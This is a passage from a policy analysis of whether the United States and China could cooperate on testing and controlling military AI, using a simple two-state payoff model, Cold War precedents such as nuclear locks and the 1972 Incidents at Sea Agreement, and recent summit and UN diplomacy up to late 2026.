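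The study's example of a shared interest is the hotline that the American and Soviet governments agreed in June 1963 to set up between their leaders. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments still thought they might fight each other, but neither wanted a war to start by accident or misunderstanding.

### A model with two states

This illustrative model uses invented numbers, with gains and losses measured in points. Two identical states each decide whether to take care with an autonomous weapon, for example by testing it for another year.

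| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | What care costs a state in lost speed | 4, 7 or 10 |
| *d* | How much care cuts the chance of an accidental attack | 0.1 |
| *m* | What an accident costs the weapon's owner | 10 |
| *E* | What an accident costs each state through escalation | 50 |
| *b* | What a state gains when its rival's weapon fails | 20 |

A state can gain and lose from the same accident. Suppose a Chinese drone sinks a Philippine coastguard ship by mistake. The United States gains if China is embarrassed and grounds its drones, but loses if it is drawn into a war alongside the Philippines, its ally.

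A state that takes care pays *k* and avoids its own loss and its share of the escalation, each multiplied by *d*. It will therefore take care without an agreement if

*k* < *d*(*m* + *E*) = 0.1 × (10 + 50) = 6

If the rival takes care too, the state avoids more escalation but sees fewer of the rival's weapons fail. The rival's care is therefore worth *d*(*E* − *b*), or 3 points. Both states gain from mutual care if

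*k* < *d*(*m* + 2*E* − *b*) = 0.1 × (10 + 100 − 20) = 9

An agreement adds something only when the cost of care lies between 6 and 9.

| Cost of care | What each state does alone | Each state's gain if both take care | What an agreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Takes care | 5 | Nothing, since both already take care |
| 7 | Skips care | 2 | 2 points for each state |
| 10 | Skips care | −1 | Nothing, since both would lose by it |

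When care uses up 7 points, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is one point better off skipping care whatever its rival does, but both are better off if both take care than if neither does. A state that takes care alone gives up 7 points to save 6, so it loses one, while its rival gains 3 without taking care. If both take care, each gains 2.

The room for agreement is the gap between the two thresholds, *d*(*E* − *b*), so it exists only if *E* is greater than *b*. The owner's loss, *m*, doesn't affect the gap because it raises both thresholds equally, so the fear of losing expensive drones gives a general a good reason to test them but not to negotiate with the enemy.

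If *b* rises from 20 to 60, the upper threshold falls to 5, below the lower one, and there is no longer room for an agreement to take care. At a cost of 5.5, each state would still take care by itself, but both would be half a point better off if neither did. In theory they could agree to skip their tests, but this would not be in the interest of the people killed in the extra accidents. Those deaths affect the model's results only to the extent that the two governments care about them.

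The states may also differ. Suppose care lowers each state's payoff by 7 points, and the United States puts *b* at 20 while China puts it at 60. The United States would gain 2 points from mutual care and China would lose 2. The United States could offer China something in return, but it would have to give up its entire gain to bring China back to zero.

### Why it is hard to check a rival's care

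The model's most serious omission is that neither state can easily see whether the other is taking care. An article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, makes the general point that states can lie more easily when a technology gives little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

Secrecy matters most in the middle case, where both states gain from an agreement but each is tempted to cheat. Over ten years, a state that keeps the agreement gains 20 points. A state that secretly takes no care gains 3 points a year until its rival finds out and stops taking care too. Cheating from the start therefore gains more than keeping the agreement only if it stays hidden for at least seven years. Hiding it that long would be difficult with a fleet of ships but may be quite easy with a test programme.

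A rival could learn something about how careful a state is from its accident record, but only slowly. Suppose a careless state has a 15 percent chance of an accident each year and a careful one has a 5 percent chance. A rival that starts out thinking the state is equally likely to be careful or careless should put the chance that it is careful at 53 percent after one year without an accident, and at about 75 percent after ten such years. An accident would not prove that the state is careless, because careful states have them too.

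The case for an agreement is in one respect stronger than in the model, which treats the loss from taking care as fixed. Part of that loss comes from falling behind a rival who hurries, so it shrinks when both states take care. Horowitz and Scharre describe a possible "race to the bottom", in which each military rushes its tests because it thinks the other is doing so. If a state loses 10 points by slowing down alone, and 4 of those come from falling behind, it loses only 6 when both slow down. Mutual care would then bring each state a net gain of 3 points instead of a net loss of 1.

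Fear of a first strike can also make governments less careful with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that countries confident in their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike, have less reason to take risks with AI in nuclear operations. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may think that a slower but safer warning system would leave it too little time to respond.

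The harm from escalation can also change. If a hotline helped leaders recognize accidents and cut *E* from 50 to 30, the thresholds would fall to 4 and 5. Accidents would do less damage, but for that reason a state for which care costs 5.5 would stop taking it.

### Do states want their rivals' weapons to fail?

The most obvious objection to the idea that rivals share an interest in reliability is that states spend a lot of money making each other's weapons unreliable. They jam radio links, build decoys and look for software flaws. Better testing by a rival would undo some of that work.

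This objection applies to missiles that miss, but not to missiles that hit the wrong ship. The model gives both kinds of failure the same *b* and *E*. For a missile that lands harmlessly in the sea, *b* is large and *E* is close to zero. For a drone that attacks a neutral tanker during a tense week, *E* could be enormous. Rivals are therefore much more likely to share an interest in preventing unintended engagements than in reliability as a whole.

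Rivals may share a stronger interest in governability than in reliability, because a better stop command doesn't make a weapon more accurate. According to Horowitz and Scharre, a government that agrees to a ceasefire may be unable to recall autonomous weapons that have lost their communications link. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which American and British troops fought after negotiators had signed a peace treaty because the news hadn't reached them. Once leaders on both sides want to stop fighting, each side benefits if the other can recall its weapons.

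War also changes each side's incentives. In peacetime, a faulty drone gives its owner's rival little advantage and might start a war. Once the two states are fighting, another accident may add little to the escalation, while every faulty enemy weapon saves lives on the other side. An agreement that suits both in peacetime could therefore collapse when fighting starts. Early twentieth-century attempts to restrain submarines failed partly for this reason. A submarine that surfaced to follow the old rules on stopping merchant ships exposed itself to attack, so navies had a strong incentive to break them.

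### Would safer weapons mean more fighting?

Leaders may use a weapon more often if they trust it. A president who wouldn't send pilots or an unreliable drone across a border might send a drone that almost never hits the wrong target. Horowitz and Scharre think AI could change leaders' willingness to take risks if those leaders believe it endangers fewer lives or strikes more precisely.

More frequent use can cancel out the safety benefit of making a weapon more reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident on each mission and flies ten missions a year, for an average of 0.1 accidents a year. If better testing cuts the chance to 0.4 percent but the military then flies 30 missions a year, the average rises to 0.12. At the lower rate, accidents become more frequent than before once the drone flies more than 25 missions a year.

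This is a good reason to limit when leaders may use autonomous weapons, but not to leave the weapons faulty, because a government in a crisis may deploy whatever it has. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". He evidently thought speed might tempt militaries to use machines that make bad decisions.

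Even weapons that work as their designers intended can endanger both sides. If two fleets of drones respond to each other within seconds, people may not have time to stop a skirmish from spreading. Better testing would solve that problem only if it also covered how the two fleets behaved together, and neither side could check that without knowing a lot about the other's software.

### Helping a rival to be careful

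A state might also strengthen its rival by sharing ways to make AI safe. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a 2019 policy brief for Georgetown's CSET, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania argue that cooperation could reduce accidents and miscalculations, but could also help competitors to deploy military AI "more quickly and effectively". They leave open how much each country cares about safety when it fields weapons. This matters because a state already determined to test thoroughly would gain less from foreign advice.

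RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a "seatbelt-and-brakes" problem. People can drive a car faster if it has good brakes, and a military can field AI sooner if somebody has helped it find the faults. Horowitz and Scharre raise the same concern about testing standards, and think a state has to weigh the danger of an opponent having more effective weapons against the danger of that opponent having unsafe ones.

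In the model, sharing a testing method can still benefit the United States. Suppose care costs 7 points, so neither state takes it. The United States then publishes a method that cuts China's cost to 5, which makes care worthwhile for China. The United States gains 3 points from the lower risk of escalation, after subtracting what it would have gained from Chinese failures. If the method also makes Chinese weapons more effective in other ways, sharing it is worthwhile only if that harms the United States by less than 3 points.

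Unlike a mutual promise, sharing of this kind wouldn't require the United States to inspect Chinese laboratories, which China would almost certainly refuse to allow. China would use the method because it benefits from doing so, whether or not anyone is watching.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with its main rival, the Soviet Union (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to the paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information.

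Locks are unusually suitable for sharing with a rival because they don't make a bomb more powerful or accurate. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want the control that locks provide. A general who needs a code from the capital to fire a missile is less likely to start a war by himself and less able to threaten his own government. The United States therefore had an interest in Soviet locks whether or not the two sides trusted each other.

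An autonomous weapon can have controls such as a code that headquarters must send before launch, a timer that ends the mission, and a stop command that an enemy can't fake. American and Chinese engineers could discuss the general design of each without revealing the codes or how the weapon finds its targets. Each side would presumably build its own version, since neither would trust a device made by its rival.

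Target recognition is much harder to separate from the weapon's performance. If engineers improve an algorithm so that it no longer mistakes buses for missile carriers, it may also find more missile carriers. A method for testing that algorithm could help both protect civilians and destroy the other side's missiles. The precedent therefore supports sharing ways to control weapons more than sharing ways to make them accurate.

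Locks also don't remove the worry about use, because a government that feels safer about its weapons may spread them among more units or keep them closer to a border. The transfer is good evidence that a state can see an advantage in making a rival's weapons safer, but we can't infer from it how much safer Soviet weapons became.

### What could rivals work on together?

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. States coordinate when they pursue a common goal separately, for instance by each promising to test its drones against jamming. They collaborate when they work together, for instance by testing drones on the same range. Coordination reveals less to the other side, but each state has to trust the other's account of what it does.

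They then consider four risks of cooperating on AI safety. Joint work might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a rival do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They judge research on verification and shared protocols less risky than work on infrastructure or evaluations. Their paper covers AI safety in general, so the weapons examples below are illustrative.

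| Area | What rivals might do about weapons | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirm that a drone's software has a time limit without seeing the rest of the code | Inspectors learn secrets, or a rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agree on what counts as an AI accident and when to report one | A state pushes for rules that suit its own interests |
| Infrastructure | Build a shared simulator for testing collision avoidance | A rival uses it to develop weapons, or tampers with it |
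| Evaluations | Write a joint test for telling buses from missile carriers | The test shows a rival what to improve |

Verification would address the model's main weakness by letting a state prove that it was taking care. The paper suggests developing verification methods openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make hidden backdoors harder to plant. But it calls mathematical methods for proving that AI meets a specification "severely underdeveloped", especially for complex autonomous systems, so an agreement that relied on them could not start soon.

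The paper's ranking covers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. A shared definition of an accident is safe to negotiate partly because it reveals little. It could still help if it led two navies to report near misses they would otherwise hide, though neither would want to tell the other how its own boat failed.

Horowitz and Scharre discuss several confidence-building measures, steps states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of accidental war. Four concern testing. Leaders could publicly insist on good tests, publish their testing procedures without describing particular weapons, agree on international standards, or let civilian scientists study AI safety together. Horowitz and Scharre compare this joint research to the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. These steps demand little of states, but a military could announce an excellent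 testing procedure and not follow it.

Their most promising idea is an agreement on how autonomous systems behave when they meet. It would build on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for dangerous manoeuvres by their navies. A modern version might require uncrewed boats to stay 500 metres from crewed warships. Each navy could check compliance by radar without seeing the other's code. States could also program their drones never to fire first, which would protect both sides as long as neither thought the first shot would decide the battle.

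Such rules make the results of careless testing visible without requiring a state to prove that it tested its boats, because a badly tested boat would probably break the rules more often. But a boat could keep its distance for years and still misidentify a target the first time its owner allowed it to fire.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are, perhaps with lights or radio signals, and keeping them out of some disputed areas. Markings work only if states have no reason to lie, and a navy may not want its opponent to know whether anyone is steering a boat. Exclusion zones are also difficult, because the areas where accidents are most dangerous are often those that both states claim, and withdrawing boats could look like giving up the claim.

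In a February 2020 article, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the PLA advocated similar confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and he also cited the 1972 agreement. The article does not show that his superiors agreed.

### Who would do the talking?

RAND sees less risk in non-technical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk, thresholds for dangerous behaviour, and lessons from running a safety institute. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* suggests that militaries could eventually hold talks on testing and verification. It notes that militaries tend to assume the worst about each other. A Chinese officer who hears that American drones have passed more tests may therefore conclude that the United States is getting ready to use them.

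For now, much of the detailed discussion takes place in "Track II" talks, where experts meet but cannot commit their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one such dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. American and Chinese members of the two delegations jointly wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

Scientists cooperate more readily than governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Most of this work is civilian, however, and doesn't mean that the two countries' armies would share missile test results.

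Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China shows what is possible and how easily it can stall. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the American scientist Siegfried Hecker recalls that work on nuclear science, civil nuclear safety and security followed the political opening of the early 1970s. The United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn, but both wanted to cooperate. An American lead in AI safety therefore wouldn't by itself rule out cooperation, although a government that fears losing its lead may share less.

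About ten years ago, the US and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed their official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries back to the centre for two days of unofficial talks.

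## What have the United States and China agreed about military AI?

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific point that both governments have publicly endorsed. Two years later, an American official announced a broader understanding about humans in military decisions, but the Chinese account of the same meeting does not mention it. The two governments do not appear to have agreed on how to test an autonomous weapon or who must be able to stop one.

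### Declarations and summits

The US State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It closely follows the Pentagon's own principles in calling for rigorous testing and a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the nonbinding declaration, but China and Russia have not.

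China's failure to endorse the declaration is weak evidence that it objects to testing, because endorsement would have meant accepting rules that a rival, the United States, had adapted from American policy. The February version also asked states to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. American officials removed that line in November, so the declaration no longer covers human control over nuclear use, the one subject on which China later agreed with the United States.

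The Dutch and South Korean governments started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action". It warned that fielding AI without enough testing could cause inadvertent harm, and also that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage, so both cautious governments and those in a hurry to adopt AI could endorse it.

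China sent a delegation to the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the summit's "blueprint for action", which the United States and about 60 other governments supported. One passage of the blueprint stressed human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry said little more than that it would remain open and constructive. The nuclear passage was probably not the main obstacle, since Xi affirmed a similar principle with Biden two months later. China may have preferred to make the commitment directly to the United States, or to discuss military AI at the United Nations.

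At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, the United States joined China in not endorsing the declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. Neither the United States nor China appears to have objected publicly to specific wording on testing or control.

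| Text | United States | China | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Enough testing before use, without falling behind |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Rigorous testing and a way to respond to unintended behaviour |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Human control, including over nuclear use |
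| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Human responsibility and rigorous testing |

### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it and China abstained. In November 2025 the Trump administration voted against a resolution to speed up work on rules, while China abstained again. China has been less obstructive than the United States in recent votes, although abstaining does not commit it to anything.

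In October 2026, 163 states supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). Such resolutions aren't binding, so a vote for negotiations doesn't mean that a government would accept limits on its own weapons.

The two governments have cooperated more easily on civilian AI. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on the subject. The American resolution explicitly covered only non-military AI.

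### The review conference in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could have blocked the plan.

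The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument". A News reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed major powers, including Russia and the United States, for the weaker wording.

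Neither report lists China among the opponents. But China didn't need to oppose the plan openly once others had, and the outcome fits its position that a treaty should wait until states have agreed on definitions.

American and Chinese diplomats both let the new mandate pass, which shows only that they will keep talking. Agreement will be harder when the experts specify what a weapon must be able to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would amount to an international reliability standard, and governments would have to decide how much unpredictability to allow.

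### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", wording similar to that in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese government's account includes both points, but the leaders did not sign a joint document.

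Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department publicly invited China and Russia to match it. But the three allies had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, while the sentence from Lima mentions only the decision.

The difference matters because a president decides based on what warning systems report. Suppose an AI program checks satellite data for missile launches once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It would raise a false alarm about every two years, since a year has 525,600 minutes. If one came during a crisis, a human might have to decide how to respond within ten minutes and with no other information. Both governments could still say they had kept their word, because a human had made the decision.

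The sentence also doesn't specify which human has control. It could be a president, or a submarine captain to whom the leadership has delegated the decision in advance. The sentence doesn't cover conventional weapons that could start a nuclear war, either. If an autonomous American submarine sank a Chinese missile submarine by mistake, no machine would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, but Chinese leaders might well think an attack on their nuclear forces had begun.

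The two governments did not set up a way to check compliance, and it is hard to see how they could, because an inspector would need access to each country's most secret computers.

The promise probably required little change from either side, since neither was known to be planning to let software launch nuclear weapons. In the model of two careful or careless states, this looks like the case where both would be careful anyway, so an agreement adds little. It may still reassure each government about the other. It also gives an officer a presidential statement to cite if someone later proposes automating a launch.

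Neither government appears to have repeated the sentence in a joint text since. They had an obvious opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration on peace. The declaration repeats Ronald Reagan's line from 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists its other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but not AI.

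The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that it has no date, venue or agenda. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China still rejects three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Croucher also notes that the five permanent members of the Security Council reaffirmed the same words about nuclear war in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

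### From one meeting in Geneva to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. American officials said beforehand that they did not expect any joint result. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

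Talks on AI resumed under Trump in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic consultations. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged at the White House a few days later that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology.

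They then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on that term, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If "super intelligence" means only the most advanced models, a simple program that steers a drone boat might fall outside the dialogue as the White House describes it. Trump seems to use the term for AI in general, though, so the difference may only be branding.

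Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the American side, described the dialogue's aims in early November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two countries would warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents, share ways of testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He did not mention weapons, and the reference to testing before release suggests commercial models, since "release" is not the usual term for putting a weapon into service.

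Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, which could count as the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials or named any military members of the dialogue. This is a serious gap because neither the US Treasury nor China's trade negotiators can order a navy to report a faulty drone.

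### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, but he described it in two ways that aren't equivalent.

*Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) quotes one version of the agreement: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, because it would apply to a drone that chooses which truck to attack and even to a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles.

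The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the other version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An admiral could meet that standard by ordering an attack on a port and sending 500 drones to pick their own targets. Almost any armed force already meets it. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who watches the attack on a screen but cannot stop it is arguably involved.

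China's published account is shorter. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions.

Xi may well have agreed with what Bessent described, because Chinese diplomats have called for human control of weapons since 2021. But the three-way declaration of the same day shows that the governments can publish a common text when they want one. Ozimek notes that the American, Chinese and Russian versions differ mainly in how they order the leaders and countries. The AI understanding has no such text, so nobody can check which of Bessent's versions is right.

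On 20 November, Trump told reporters, "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". On 16 November, three days before the meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The Chinese economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Trump's remark in the same article, "Whoever wins SI wins", supports that reading. That aim doesn't rule out agreement on safety, but China will find it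 harder to agree to slower deployment with a rival that is trying to stay ahead.

### What American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a similar danger without requiring either side to change its weapons. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. Neither government wanted a reckless captain to start a war, and in May 1972 they signed rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave.

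Ships watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots had to take care when approaching ships. Each navy had to warn of exercises that could endanger shipping, and the two navies met every year to go over complaints.

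The agreement left each navy free to choose its own guns, missiles and training. A captain could see a violation from his bridge and photograph it, so neither side had to inspect the other's ships. At annual meetings, naval officers could discuss near misses without turning them into disputes between governments. The meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

The United States and China have had comparable rules since 2014, when their defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe encounters at sea, which they later extended to the air. The results are discouraging. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China also suspended the two militaries' talks on maritime safety in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives,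 visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024.

Still, the Pentagon could publish photographs and videos of the intercepts, so outsiders could judge how close the fighters had come. It could not have published similar evidence of whether China was following a rule about how thoroughly to test its software.

### Which commitments are within reach?

Conduct rules for uncrewed boats and aircraft are probably the most useful step available, because the two militaries already have a memorandum they could extend. They would first have to agree on the legal status of these craft. The law of the sea defines a warship as having a commander and a crew, so the status of an uncrewed boat is unclear. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. China said it had removed a hazard to shipping, while the Pentagon said China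 had unlawfully taken American property.

Software would also need more exact rules than captains did. The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans preferred to leave it to seamen's judgment. An experienced captain knows roughly what "well clear" means in fog or a narrow strait, but an engineer programming an uncrewed boat needs a specific distance, or several for different conditions. The two navies would have to agree on those distances.

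The incident channel could help too, if it reached the armed forces. If an American drone boat rammed a Chinese patrol vessel, engineers might need weeks to find out whether the software was at fault, but the navy could report within minutes that nobody had ordered the collision and that it had recalled its other boats. Chinese officers would have some reason to believe this if they could see the boats turning round.

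A communication channel is useful only if both sides respond. Xi spoke in Shenzhen of the need for open communication channels and ways to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, but Beijing has also cut off military contacts to show displeasure. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides could agree to keep this channel open during political disputes, when an accident would be most dangerous.

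Both governments have already affirmed the nuclear sentence, so it would be easy to include in a joint text. Extending it to "informing and executing" a decision would be harder, because both militaries want AI to help them detect attacks. The governments might instead agree that a person must compare any AI warning with a separate source before passing it to the leadership. Neither could verify that the other was complying, but the rule would give officers a procedure they can follow.

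The two countries are further from agreeing on commitments about a weapon's design. A promise to build a working stop command into every drone would be very hard to verify. A navy could demonstrate such a command by inviting its rival to watch it launch 20 boats and then recall them all. The observers would see the command work without learning how the boats find their targets. However, the navy would choose its best boats and a day without jamming.
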